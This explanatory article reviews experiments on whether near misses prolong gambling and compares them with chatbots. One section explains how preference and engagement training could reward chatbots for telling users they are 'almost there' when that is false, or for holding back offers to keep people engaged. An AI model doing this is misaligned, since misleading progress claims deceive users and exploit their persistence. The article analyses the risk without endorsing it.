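# Near-miss effects in gambling and chatbot encouragement

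## Near misses, unpredictable rewards and chatbot training

In gambling, a near miss is a losing outcome that resembles a win. On a slot machine that pays for three cherries, two cherries followed by a lemon is a near miss. A lemon, a bell and a plum is a full miss, a loss that does not look like a win. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses make players more likely to keep playing than full misses do, even though both cost the same stake. Researchers now call this the near-miss effect, and they still dispute whether it exists.

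A similar question arises for chatbots, because companies train them partly on what people approve of or keep using. A chatbot may assure the user that success is close, hold an offer back for the next message, or give a good reply one time and a poor one the next. These patterns somewhat resemble those of a slot machine, but how closely is unclear. No known study has tested directly for a near-miss effect in chatbots, so gambling research provides only an analogy.

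### What makes a miss near

A slot machine designer can change how close losses look to wins without changing the odds. Crystal (2021), in *The Near Miss Effect and the Framing of Lotteries*, measures this closeness by counting how many reels would have to change to turn a loss into the nearest win. A machine with three reels and two equally likely symbols, seven and bar, has eight possible outcomes. If three sevens and three bars both win, the player wins a quarter of the time, and each of the six losing outcomes is one symbol away from a win. If the winning lines are instead seven, seven, seven and bar, bar, seven, the odds are the same, but two of the six losses are two symbols away. Someone who treats all losses alike has no reason to prefer either machine, but in Crystal's model, someone who takes closeness as a sign of imminent success will prefer the first because it seems to offer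 better odds.

Counting symbols ignores the order in which the reels stop. If they stop from left to right, a player who gets cherry, cherry, lemon can hope to win until the last reel stops, while a player who gets lemon, cherry, cherry knows after the first two reels that the spin has lost. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reserve the term "near miss" for losses in which the non-matching symbol comes last. Two experiments on "near misses" may therefore involve slightly different kinds of loss.

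Outside the casino, a near miss is often informative, meaning that it carries true information about the chance of success next time. A beginner at basketball whose free throw hits the rim learns that the throw was nearly right and can repeat most of it with a small correction. A person learning such a skill benefits from noticing near misses, or as the neuroscientist Luke Clark put it in Discover's *Slot Machine Near Misses Are Perfectly Tuned to Stoke the Addiction*, "the brain should pay attention to near-misses".

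A slot machine offers nothing of the kind. Pisklak and colleagues describe how a modern machine runs through about 4.3 billion pseudo-random values, at roughly a thousand a second, and how the value at the moment of the bet fixes where the reels stop. If the chance of winning is p, it is p after any kind of loss:

P(win next | near miss) = P(win next | full miss) = p

A near miss is useful feedback for a basketball player because the next shot is more likely to go in than it would be after a wild throw, whereas two cherries on a slot machine don't signal a better chance of winning on the next spin.

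### Schedules, extinction and conditioned reinforcers

Skinner's suggestion and its vocabulary came from his work with animals. He described the basic method in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957). A hungry pigeon stands in a box and pecks at a lit disk. When a peck brings up a tray of grain for a few seconds, the bird pecks more often afterwards, which means the grain has reinforced the pecking. If the experimenter then disconnects the tray, the pecking dies away. Psychologists call this phase extinction, and the number of pecks during it is a measure of persistence.

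Few actions are rewarded every time, so Skinner studied schedules that give rewards only some of the time. A fixed-ratio schedule might reward every tenth peck; factory piecework is the human version. A variable-ratio schedule rewards a response after a number of tries that varies unpredictably around a fixed average, and Skinner considered it central to all gambling. Variable-ratio schedules produce a lot of behaviour for very little reward. Animals on them will even use more energy responding than they get from the food.

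Strictly speaking, slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, in which the chance of a reward is the same on every spin. Knapp (1997) points out in *Behaviorism and Public Policy* that in the laboratory version of a variable-ratio schedule, the chance of a reward rises as the run of failures lengthens, because the next reward has to come before some upper limit. If slot machines worked this way, a player who could sense the change would bet small early in the run and large later on, which would make the slot machine a game of skill. Skinner generally used the broader term "variable-ratio", and most writers on gambling have followed him.

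A signal that regularly accompanies a reward can also come to strengthen behaviour, and is then called a conditioned reinforcer. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, gives praise and tokens as examples from teaching. Once a learner connects praise with something good, the praise itself supports learning and can bridge the wait until the reward arrives. Skinner explained near misses in the same way. In a passage quoted by Karhulahti (2024) in *Vitality structures in 'addictive' game design*, he says that casinos pair certain sights with money, and that "almost hitting the jack pot" then makes another play more likely.

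Pisklak and colleagues object that pairing a signal with a reward is not enough. Later research on conditioning showed that the signal has to predict the reward, and a near miss on an ordinary slot machine doesn't predict a win. They consider two ways the idea might still hold. A near miss might have an effect because it resembles a winning line, much as a pigeon that has learned to peck at one colour will also peck, more slowly, at similar ones. Or the cherry on the first reel might have an effect by itself, since it does raise the odds of three cherries until the other reels stop. They doubt that such a brief change in the odds could keep anyone gambling.

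### Why rare wins slow quitting

Unpredictable rewards are said to make people slow to give up, and some arithmetic shows one way this could happen. Suppose a machine pays with probability p on each spin and then, without notice, stops paying for good, so the player sees only losses. A working machine produces n losses in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the longer the run, the harder it is to believe that nothing has changed. If the player becomes suspicious once the run has less than a 5% chance on a working machine, this takes 2 losses at p = 0.9, since 0.1² is 1%. At p = 0.2 it takes 14, since 0.8¹³ is about 5.5% and 0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%.

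| Chance of a win on each spin | Losses in a row before the run is less than 5% likely |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 70% | 3 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 9% | 32 |

The bottom row roughly corresponds to a mechanical three-reel slot machine, based on the figure in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016). When wins are rare, the number of losses is about 3/p, so halving the win rate doubles it. Animals show a roughly similar proportion. According to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, when only one training trial in ten brings a reward, extinction takes ten times as many unrewarded trials as when every trial does.

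James and colleagues tested the idea on 122 volunteers, who played a simulated slot machine at 3p a spin and could skip any spin. Some won 70% of the time and others 30%. Once a player's balance reached £10, the next 50 spins could not win. Players used to frequent wins gave up much sooner than those used to rare wins. When there was a ten-second pause between spins, the fitted results imply that they played only about a quarter as many of the 50 spins.

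The arithmetic predicts this pattern, but the rare winners kept gambling for longer than it predicts. Nine losses should have been enough to make them suspicious, yet with the long pause they gambled on about half or more of the 50 spins. Perhaps they noticed and went on anyway, with £10 of winnings to play with. They had also needed more spins to reach £10, so the groups differed in how much practice they had as well as in how often they had won.

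Slowness to notice is one of several explanations. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017) review the alternatives in *Affective–associative two-process theory*. In the psychologist Abram Amsel's frustration theory, an animal that has often been frustrated just before a reward learns to respond to frustration by trying harder. In E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory, the animal remembers that rewards have followed failures, so a new failure prompts another try. Lowe and colleagues propose their own model, in which the expectation of getting no reward comes to guide the choice of response.

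The effect is also not universal. It appears most reliably when one group gets frequent rewards and a different group gets rare ones. When the same subjects experience both, some experiments show the usual result and others show the reverse, with the frequently rewarded response lasting longer. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports mouse experiments in which the effect did not appear once the experimenters controlled for the number of rewards per unit of time.

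Popular accounts tend to attribute persistence to the unpredictability of wins, but the arithmetic depends on how rare they are. One of the pigeons in the American Scientist article had grown used to getting food after exactly 900 pecks, a schedule with no randomness. With the tray disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours, enough to have earned about 81 rewards. James and colleagues cite an animal study that found no difference between fixed, variable and random schedules, and later work in which random schedules produced more persistence than fixed ones, particularly when rewards were very rare. Rarity seems more likely to be the main cause, with unpredictability perhaps adding to it.

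### How preference training works

This is relevant to chatbots mainly because developers train them instead of writing their replies by hand. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Preference training then adjusts it towards replies that get higher ratings from people or from a model of their preferences.

In the usual procedure, raters see a prompt with two possible replies, A and B, and choose the one they prefer. Developers collect a large number of these choices and use them to build a reward model, a second program that predicts the ratings by giving each reply a numerical score. A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects the scores with the choices:

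P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rB − rA)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies, and exp is the exponential function. The expected split among raters depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, raters should split evenly. If B leads by one point, about 73% should choose B, and if it leads by two, about 88% should. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

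The next step is optimisation, in which the chatbot generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons, using the same formula.

This process does not preserve the raters' reasons. Suppose a user's program still crashes after a suggested fix. In reply A, the chatbot admits that the whole approach may be wrong, and in reply B, it tells the user "you're almost there". If 73% of raters choose B, then B scores one point higher than A, whether they found it accurate or merely pleasant to read. A rater who never runs the program can't know whether B is true. Developers can also train on engagement signals, such as the length of a conversation or whether the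 user comes back the next day. These measure use, which can be high even when the user gets little benefit. Whether any particular chatbot has learned false encouragement this way depends on its data as well as the training method.

### From the slot machine to the chat

A progress claim is a chatbot's statement about how close the user is to success. When it follows a failed attempt, it is the closest equivalent in a chat to a slot-machine near miss such as cherry, cherry, lemon. A gambler can see the two cherries, but a chatbot user often cannot check whether a progress claim is true. If progress claims keep people going, it is probably because people believe them. The user only has to take the reply at face value, whereas Crystal's gambler has to misread the reels to feel that a win is coming.

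The claim that a user is almost there may also be true. A failed fix rules out one possible cause of a crash, and a second draft is often better than the first. Many near misses in a chat are therefore more like a basketball shot that hits the rim than a near miss on a slot machine. Comparing success rates can test this. If users succeed on the next attempt more often after "you're almost there" than after a plain admission of failure, the claim is informative, and the persistence it encourages may help them. If the two rates are the same, the claim is as uninformative as a near miss on a slot machine.

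A chatbot might also hold something back, ending a reply with an offer of one more tip, the one most people overlook. This differs from a near miss because the user hasn't failed at anything. It is more like the moment when two cherries have landed and the third reel is still turning, except that the user starts the reel by typing "yes", and the tip nearly always arrives. The offer therefore predicts its reward, which current theories of conditioned reinforcement require and a slot machine's near misses fail to do. On theory alone, the held-back offer is a stronger candidate for a conditioned reinforcer than the near miss.

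The uneven quality of chatbot replies is the obvious candidate for a variable-ratio schedule. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a good answer and then a bad one. The button that regenerates a reply is the closest equivalent to a slot machine's lever, since it gives a fresh draw on the same request. But the odds of a run of losses limit how much effect this unevenness can have. If nine replies in ten satisfy the user, two poor ones in a row are unlikely enough to suggest that something is wrong. The comparison fits better when the chatbot mostly fails, as with a stubborn bug or a picture that never comes out quite right.

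The analogy has bigger problems than these. In a casino, the payout defines a win, though perhaps not for every gambler. Karhulahti cites one, addicted by her own account, who told an interviewer "I'm not playing to win". In a chat, the user may want a correct answer, company, or a way to pass the evening, and some people might count a wrong answer in a pleasant conversation as a win. Without a definition of winning, nobody can say which replies are losses, let alone near misses. Gamblers also pay for every spin, which gives them a reason to stop and makes carrying on harmful. Another message usually costs nothing and takes only time, so persistence may be easier to produce in a chat and does less damage per turn. A chatbot also keeps answering, so there is no clear equivalent of extinction, when the rewards stop altogether.

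Even if a chatbot's rewards followed a variable-ratio schedule exactly, that would not show that anything was wrong. Skinner thought the same kind of schedule kept hunters, artists and scientists at work, and he credited it with his own devotion to the laboratory. As Knapp explains, he objected to gambling because winning does not depend on doing anything useful. A programmer who tries a dozen fixes with a chatbot before one works is rewarded in much the same pattern as a slot-machine player, but ends up with a working program.

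## Experiments on whether near misses prolong gambling

Skinner suggested that near misses encourage gambling, but the first experiment on this came 14 years later. He also saw that a casino would like near misses because this kind of encouragement "costs the owner of the device nothing" (quoted in Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017, *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*).

Researchers can test whether near misses prolong gambling by having some people play with near misses and others without, then comparing how long each group continues. Of the 41 near-miss studies that Barton and colleagues reviewed, only six measured how much people played. Three found longer sessions with near misses and three found no effect. Most of the others measured feelings, speed, or responses of the body and brain, which can't show that anyone plays for longer. The experiments on continued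 play are direct evidence about gambling but only an analogy for chatbots.

### The first experiments

Strickland and Grote (1967) rebuilt a mechanical slot machine so that every symbol was a red or green bar. Witts (2013) describes the set-up in *The Simultaneous Observing of Concurrently Available Schedules Procedure*, a dissertation on near misses. The players were 44 high-school students. For some of them, the winning colour filled 70% of the stops on the first reel, 50% on the second and 30% on the third. For the others, the order was 30%, 50%, 70%. The chance of a win was 10.5% either way, but the chance of a near miss, with the winning colour on the first two reels only, was very different:

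P(near miss, winning colour mostly early) = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 24.5%

P(near miss, winning colour mostly late) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 4.5%

After 100 compulsory spins, the students could stop or continue. Giroux (2003) reports in *Les fausses croyances et les pertes perçues comme étant presque gagnantes* that 13 of the students who saw the winning colour early continued, compared with five of the others. Pisklak and colleagues add that among those who continued, the number of extra spins did not differ significantly between the two groups. Seeing more near misses seems to have affected whether students continued, but not how long they then played.

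However, near misses may not have been the cause, because the students may have found one machine duller than the other. When the winning colour came mostly late, 70% of spins were already lost once the first reel stopped, compared with 30% when it came mostly early.

Reid (1986) repeated the experiment twice, once with cards and once with a simulated slot machine. Only the slot machine version showed the same pattern, and neither result was statistically significant. By the usual convention, this means that chance alone would produce a difference that large more than 5% of the time. Giroux nonetheless counts Reid's paper among those that support the effect.

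### The 30% result

One of the most cited experiments suggests that near misses prolong gambling most when they occur moderately often. Kassinove and Schare (2001) had 180 students play a simulated four-reel slot machine for money, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, depending on the group. After 50 spins, the machine produced no more wins or near misses, and the students could quit whenever they liked.

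| Near misses in the first 50 spins | Average further spins | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.88 | 8.06 |
| 30% | 10.26 | 11.47 |
| 45% | 6.66 | 8.22 |

Kassinove and Schare reasoned that near misses at 15% were too rare for players to connect them with winning, and that near misses at 45% came so often without a win that the connection wore off.

Pisklak and colleagues object to comparing the groups by their averages. A standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average, and here each group's standard deviation is larger than its average. If the 30% group followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 19% of its members (Pisklak and colleagues put the share at about a quarter) would have played fewer than zero spins. The real distribution must be lopsided, with many people leaving almost at once and a few staying for a long time, so the average is a poor guide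 to how long the typical player stayed. If nine people play five spins each and a tenth plays 60, the average is 10.5, about twice what nine of the ten played.

Kassinove and Schare used a test designed for roughly symmetrical data. If each group had 60 students, the 30% group played 216 more spins in total than the 45% group. Seven or eight students could account for that difference by each playing about 30 more spins than the rest. This doesn't refute the result, since a test on groups of 60 can tolerate some asymmetry.

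It is also odd that the difference appeared after the near misses had stopped. If a near miss encourages the next spin, it should do so while it is on the screen, so any effect here must have been left over from the first 50 spins. The disappearance of near misses was also a clue that the machine had changed, and some groups had a better chance of noticing it. Witts gives the win rate as 10%, so students in the 45% group had seen full misses on only 45% of spins. For them, the probability of four full misses in a row was about 4%. In the 15% group, where full misses made up 75% of spins, a run of 11 was equally unlikely. The 45% group may have left early because the change was easier to spot, and this could have hidden an effect of near misses at that rate.

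### A near miss that predicted a win

In *Near wins prolong gambling on a video lottery terminal*, Côté, Caron and colleagues (2003) had 59 players, none of them problem gamblers, use a real gambling machine of a type common in Canadian bars. The players first had to play 48 games, which included 9 wins and 12 near misses. In the final phase there were no wins. One group still saw near misses on about a quarter of games, while the other saw only full misses. The near-miss group played a third more games on average (72 versus 54). The researchers used a statistical test that doesn't assume a bell curve, so the objection to Kassinove and Schare doesn't apply to this result.

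Pisklak and colleagues found a different problem. In the compulsory games, Côté and colleagues had put a near miss immediately before every win. Nine of the 12 near misses led straight to a win, and nothing else ever did:

P(win next | near miss) = 9/12 = 75%

P(win next | any other outcome) = 0

On an ordinary slot machine these two probabilities are equal. Here the near miss was informative, so a player who had noticed the pattern had good reason to try again after one.

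The information in near misses may not explain the whole difference. If the old pattern had still held, the chance of three near misses in a row without a win would have been under 2%, yet the near-miss group kept playing through about 18 near misses before quitting. The group without near misses was also slow to quit, playing 54 games without a win.

This flaw makes the experiment more relevant to chatbots. A chatbot's "you're almost there" may often be true, just as near misses were informative in the first 48 games. By analogy, a progress claim that has usually come true might keep a user going for a while after it stops being reliable. The experiment doesn't show that uninformative near misses would also keep people playing.

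### Other rates and other results

If 30% is the best rate for prolonging play, other experiments should find something similar. Chantal and colleagues (1995) had already found a similar result with computerised roulette, but they had only ten people per group, and Giroux cites two studies from 1997 that did not confirm it. Results from later slot machine experiments varied. Some researchers count near misses as a share of all spins and others as a share of losses, so the rates below are only roughly comparable.

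| Experiment | Near-miss rates compared | Rate with the most play | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chantal and colleagues, 1995 | 0%, 33%, 66% | 33% | Yes |
| Kassinove and Schare, 2001 | 15%, 30%, 45% | 30% | Yes |
| Ghezzi and colleagues, 2006, first experiment | 0%, 33%, 66%, 100% of losses | 66% of losses | Yes |
| Daugherty and MacLin, 2007 | 0%, 15%, 30%, 45% | 45% | Yes |
| MacLin and colleagues, 2007 | 15%, 30%, 45% | 45% | No |
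| Witts, 2013 | 0%, 10%, 25%, 33%, 50% | 25% | No |

When an experiment compares near-miss rates, one group will play the longest even if near misses have no effect, so a peak means little unless repeated experiments find it at the same rate. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, give 30% of spins as the rate that best drives persistence, citing both Kassinove and Schare and Ghezzi and colleagues. But the peak in Ghezzi's experiment was at 66% of losses, which is 40% of all spins.

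Ghezzi, Wilson and Porter ran three experiments, with 680 people in total, and only the first showed an effect of near misses. In that experiment the machine kept paying out on 40% of spins, so it measured when people tired of a machine that still paid. The second experiment varied the size of the wins and the third varied the position of the matching symbols, and the near-miss rate made no significant difference in either. Even if near misses have no effect, three separate tests at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive.

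MacLin and colleagues were among the few to recruit recreational slot machine players. Their 18 gamblers could switch between three machines with different near-miss rates, first while the machines paid out and then after the wins had stopped. Whitton and Weatherly (2009) found no effect either, but they fixed each session at five minutes, so players could change how fast they spun but could not play for longer.

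The negative results are often weak as well. Witts had only five students at each near-miss rate. After the wins stopped, those who saw no near misses played on for an average of 1.2 spins, and those who saw them on 25% of spins played on for 12.4. With so few people, even this tenfold difference was not statistically significant. Players also vary widely in how long they continue. In *Impact of Jackpot And Near-Miss Magnitude On Rate And Subjective Probability*, Dillen and Dixon (2008) gave two groups of ten students the same near misses but different jackpots. The groups played 121 and 104 further spins on average, with standard deviations of 90 and 126. With that much variation, an experiment would need roughly 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Côté and colleagues reported.

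Nearly all of these people were playing with money or points from the experimenter. Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012) instead analysed casino records of 36 people playing electronic roulette. They found no sign that near misses led people to play for longer or place more bets. According to King-Parker and Sharman, near misses did affect where players bet next, with some moving away from the number that had nearly won and others moving towards it.

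Casino records cover gambling with real stakes, but players' choice of bets affects how many near misses they see. King-Parker and Sharman simulated 22,000 roulette spins under 11 betting strategies, and near misses made up between 0% and 64% of spins, depending on the strategy. Someone who spreads chips across many numbers will see more near misses than someone who bets on red, but the two may also differ in how long they would play regardless of near misses.

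### A stricter comparison

Pisklak and colleagues (published online in 2019 and in print in 2020) tried to remove most of these complications. In their first experiment, a hungry pigeon pecked at a white circle, and then three positions above it lit up or stayed dark, one after another from left to right. Three red circles meant food. Red, red, blank was a near miss, and blank, red, red was what the researchers call a far miss, a loss with as many winning symbols as a near miss but with the blank first.

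During training, wins, near misses, far misses and two other kinds of loss each came up a fifth of the time. The food then stopped. The researchers replaced every win with a near miss in one test and with a far miss in the other. All eight birds took both tests, with a new round of training in between.

The birds averaged 613 pecks in the near-miss test and 784 in the far-miss test, although they should have pecked more in the near-miss test if near misses encourage pecking. When the researchers repeated the experiment with blue circles in place of the blanks, the order was reversed, with 678 pecks in the near-miss test and 573 in the far-miss test. Neither difference was significant.

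An earlier study suggests how near misses could influence rats without prolonging play. Winstanley, Cocker and Rogers (2011) gave rats one lever to start a game and another to collect food. Pressing the collecting lever after a loss caused a delay. The rats pressed it more often after near misses than after full misses, as though they expected food. But once the food stopped, rats that saw near misses kept starting games no longer than rats that saw none.

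Pisklak and colleagues then recruited 296 psychology students for a similar computer task. Each student started with 50 Canadian cents and paid 5 cents a play, and a win paid 40 cents. One play in five won, so the students gained 3 cents a play on average and had about $9.50 after 300 plays. From then on no play could win, and the researchers gave no hint that anything had changed. Some students saw near misses in place of the wins, and others saw far misses.

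The students could leave with their money at any time, and 118 did so before the wins stopped. That left 178 to analyse, 89 in each condition. The two conditions were identical up to that point, so the early departures should not have favoured either one. Many of those who stayed played more than 100 more times and lost over half of what they had earned.

After a correction for lopsided data, the comparison of near and far misses gave a p-value of .148. This means chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time if the type of miss made no difference. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.42, so the results were about 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Statisticians usually regard a ratio below 3 as weak evidence.

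The study could easily have missed a small effect. Pisklak and colleagues designed it to detect a medium-sized effect, and reliably detecting a difference as small as the one they observed would take about 650 people. The two conditions were also quite similar. Near misses made up 40% of plays in the near-miss condition and 20% in the far-miss condition. If a modest number of near misses is enough to keep people playing, both groups saw enough. Far misses also contain matching symbols, so they look more like wins than three different symbols do. The experiment mainly tested whether it matters that the matching symbols come first, which is only part of what Skinner had suggested.

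### Whether extinction is a good test

Most of these experiments assume that a signal that encourages play will also keep people or animals going once the rewards have stopped. Pisklak and colleagues tested this assumption with eight new pigeons. This time a single coloured circle appeared after the pigeon had responded. One colour always came before food, and another never did. The birds also began pecking at the circles, although this earned them nothing. About 99% of these pecks were at the food colour, so the birds had clearly learned what it meant.

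The researchers then stopped the food but kept showing the colours. The food colour appeared 80% of the time in one test and 20% of the time in the other. The birds pecked almost the same total number of times in both tests (p = .985). If a reliable signal of food prolongs pecking, they should have pecked far more in the 80% test.

This result makes the earlier failures to find a near-miss effect harder to interpret. The food colour had predicted food every time, unlike a slot machine's near misses, which do not predict wins, yet it did not prolong pecking in extinction. If the test cannot detect the influence of such a strong signal, it may well fail to detect that of a near miss. In *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, the University of Alberta's announcement of the research, Willis (2019) says that the near-miss effect "may not exist at all". The experiments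 are only weak evidence for that possibility.

One likely reason for the failure is that the test itself destroys the effect it is meant to measure. Each time the signal appears without a reward, the animal learns that the signal no longer predicts one, so a signal that appears more often loses its effect sooner. Witts adds that the change from training to extinction can be easy to notice, and that people leave experiments for unrelated reasons, such as having a class or needing the toilet.

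In the pigeon experiment, the birds' pecking at the food colour shows that they expected food. The researchers did not separately show that the colour could reinforce another action, such as pecking the white circle. If it could not, the extinction test's result was correct. With only eight birds, the data were also compatible with a difference of about 160 pecks in either direction.

Extinction tests can miss real effects, but this weakness matters less for positive results because it does not necessarily produce false ones. It is therefore not a reason to dismiss the longer play that Côté and colleagues found. The objection to their study is that its near misses predicted wins.

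Witts used a method that does not depend on extinction. Three simulated slot machines kept changing places on a screen, and students could press a button to reveal which was which. When the machines differed in how often they won, six of the ten students pressed the button at least once and then generally favoured the machine that won most often. Another 19 students showed no overall preference when the machines differed only in their near-miss rates. This negative result is more convincing because the method had already detected a preference based on win rates. However, the groups were again small, and the method measured choice between machines rather than how long people kept playing.

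### Research since 2020

Recent experiments have mostly measured outcomes other than how long people play. King-Parker and Sharman report an objection by Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), who argue that Pisklak and colleagues left out conditions the effect may need, such as spinning reels that stop in turn and the busier display of a modern machine. The circles in the Pisklak experiments did appear one after another, though. Pisklak and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They kept the display plain on purpose and point out that neither Kassinove and Schare nor Côté and colleagues had said the effect depended on such details.

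Quaglieri, Pizzo and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling and virtual reality*, found that among 36 students playing a virtual slot machine, those who reported more gambling problems bet more after near misses than after other losses. This does not settle whether near misses prolong gambling, because a person can bet more without playing longer.

### Students, recreational gamblers and problem gamblers

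Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums or points. Near misses that did not predict wins had no dependable effect on how long these students played. There may still be a small effect, or a larger one under conditions nobody has identified. The clearest increase in play was among the gamblers in the Côté experiment, for whom near misses had predicted wins.

The evidence on people who gamble for recreation is thinner. MacLin and colleagues studied 18 of them and found no significant difference. The 36 casino players in the roulette records did not play longer after near misses either, but nobody controlled which outcomes they saw.

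Giroux is one of the few researchers to have tested problem gamblers' choices directly. She had 28 men, all probable pathological gamblers, play one machine with near misses and one without, then choose which to keep playing. More chose the machine with near misses, but they did not stake more money on it. In a separate survey of 105 men who gambled on such machines, almost nine in ten said they had carried on after a near miss. But gamblers carry on after most losses, so this figure means little without a comparison with full misses.

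Barton and colleagues found nine studies of near misses in problem or at-risk gamblers, but these mainly measured brain or bodily responses. Researchers have barely tested whether near misses prolong play in problem gamblers, whom the effect would harm most.

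## Experiments on motivation, betting and the word "almost"

Researchers still dispute whether near misses prolong gambling, but near misses could also make someone want the next spin more, start it sooner or bet more on it. Experimenters have measured all three. A few have also changed what a near miss is called, which is the closest laboratory parallel to a chatbot telling a user "almost". All of these experiments used gambling games, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy.

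### Less pleasant but more motivating

For *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) built a simulated slot machine whose two reels had the same six symbols. Either the player or the computer chose a symbol on the left reel. The right reel then spun for about three to six seconds. The player won 50p if the same symbol stopped on the winning line, and lost nothing otherwise. If it stopped one place above or below the line, the spin was a near miss. One spin in six won, two in six were near misses and three in six were full misses, the same proportions that a fair six-symbol reel would give.

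Forty students played 60 spins each, rating after every spin how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the symbol themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than full misses but wanted to continue more. A month-long chatbot trial has since examined this split between liking and wanting. When the computer had chosen the symbol, near misses made the students less keen to continue. The students rated their chances higher when they had chosen, although the odds were the same.

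Both effects were modest. When each person's ratings are compared with their own, dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of people gives the effect in standard deviations:

Wish to continue: 2.66 / √40 = 0.42

Pleasantness: −2.75 / √40 = −0.43

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Everyone played the same number of spins, so the ratings can't show whether near misses would have kept anyone playing longer.

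Clark and colleagues also scanned 15 other volunteers with functional MRI, which uses blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Wins activated several areas, including the ventral striatum, which is involved in processing rewards, and the anterior insula, which is involved in bodily feelings and cravings. Near misses activated both areas more than full misses did.

However, these two areas responded to near misses no matter who had chosen the symbol. In the first experiment, near misses increased the wish to play only when the player had chosen it, so win-like activity in these areas doesn't seem to be enough to make people want to continue. Personal choice did affect activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, part of a region that helps animals decide how much effort a reward is worth. This effect was clearly significant only for near misses where the symbol passed through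 the winning line and stopped just beyond it.

### Online replications

Lucas Palmer repeated parts of this research with people recruited online, using a three-reel machine on which one spin in three was a near miss. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) describes the experiments, which Palmer, Ferrari and Clark published in 2024. The sample sizes below come from a preprint (Palmer, 2023).

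| Experiment | People | After near misses, compared with full misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 169 | Greater wish to continue, and higher pleasantness |
| 1b | 148 | Higher pleasantness |
| 2 | 170 | Faster start to the next spin |
| 3 | 172 | Larger next bet |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers had registered their plans before looking at the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Palmer, Ferrari and Clark report one change to those plans in *Open Practices Disclosure*. In the betting experiment, they switched to a test that doesn't assume a bell curve because the bets did not follow one.

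With samples this large, even small differences can be statistically significant. In a simple paired comparison of 169 people, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is enough, which is about a third of the size of the effect Clark and colleagues found. Small changes could still cost a gambler money. If near misses made someone play 5% faster and bet 5% more, that person would lose about 10% more per hour (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10).

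The wish to continue rose as it had in 2009, but the pleasantness result was the opposite of the 2009 one in both of Palmer's samples. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss*, Jin and Yin (2026) had 30 students play a wheel-of-fortune game. On a seven-point scale, the average urge to play the next round was 5.6 after near misses and 4.7 after full misses. Pleasantness was about 2 out of 7 after both. The increase in motivation after near misses therefore seems more dependable than any particular change in pleasure.

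The experiments may have produced different results on pleasure because they used different kinds of near miss. In the 2009 experiment, a symbol could stop just short of the winning line or just past it. Palmer's near misses were two matching symbols followed by a different one. Hultman, Vadlin and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomic responses during Gambling*, review evidence that stopping short and overshooting feel different. When a symbol stops short, the player can imagine it moving one more place and winning, but when it overshoots, the player has seen the win arrive and then disappear, which may cause regret.

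The evidence is inconsistent on which kind of near miss motivates people more. In the 2009 experiment, the increase in motivation came mainly from overshooting. Later experiments, including some by Clark's group, found that stopping short was more pleasant and motivating.

Wanting to gamble does not always lead to more gambling. In a preregistered experiment, Stange and Dixon (2020) found that near misses on scratch cards increased the urge to gamble but did not change what people did next (*Scratch card near-miss outcomes increase the urge to gamble*). The effect on choice may depend on how often a game pays. In *Implicit Valuation of the Near-Miss is Dependent on Outcome Context*, people chose between two simulated slot machines, and near misses made them value a machine more if it rarely paid but less if it often did.

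### Why a near miss might motivate

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each has trouble with some of these results. One is that just missing a goal is frustrating, and the frustration drives people to try again. A near miss should certainly be more disappointing than a full miss, because the player has come to expect more. The size of the surprise is called the prediction error:

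prediction error = reward received − reward expected

On Clark's machine, a one-in-six chance of 50p was worth about 8p. If a slowing reel makes a win feel 50% likely, the player now expects 25p, and a loss gives a prediction error of −25p. For a player whose expectation never rose, the error is only about −8p. This could explain why the students disliked near misses, but as Clark and colleagues point out, it does not explain why an unpleasant surprise would make anyone want to play more. Frustration theory offers an explanation for that, but it does not easily explain why Palmer's players found near misses more pleasant than full misses.

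A near miss might instead work because it looks like a win and so produces a weaker version of the same response. This fits Palmer's pleasantness ratings but not the faster play. Players usually pause after a reward, so a near miss that acts like a small reward should delay the next spin. Frustration should shorten the pause, and Daly and Tan, in *Slot Machine Near Wins*, use this difference to separate the two explanations. Clark and colleagues also object that a near miss increased motivation only when the player had chosen the symbol, even though it looked equally close to a win whoever had chosen it.

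Clark and colleagues favour the explanation that players mistake near misses on the reels for signs of growing skill, like a basketball shot that hits the rim. This mistake is more likely when players have made a choice that seems to matter.

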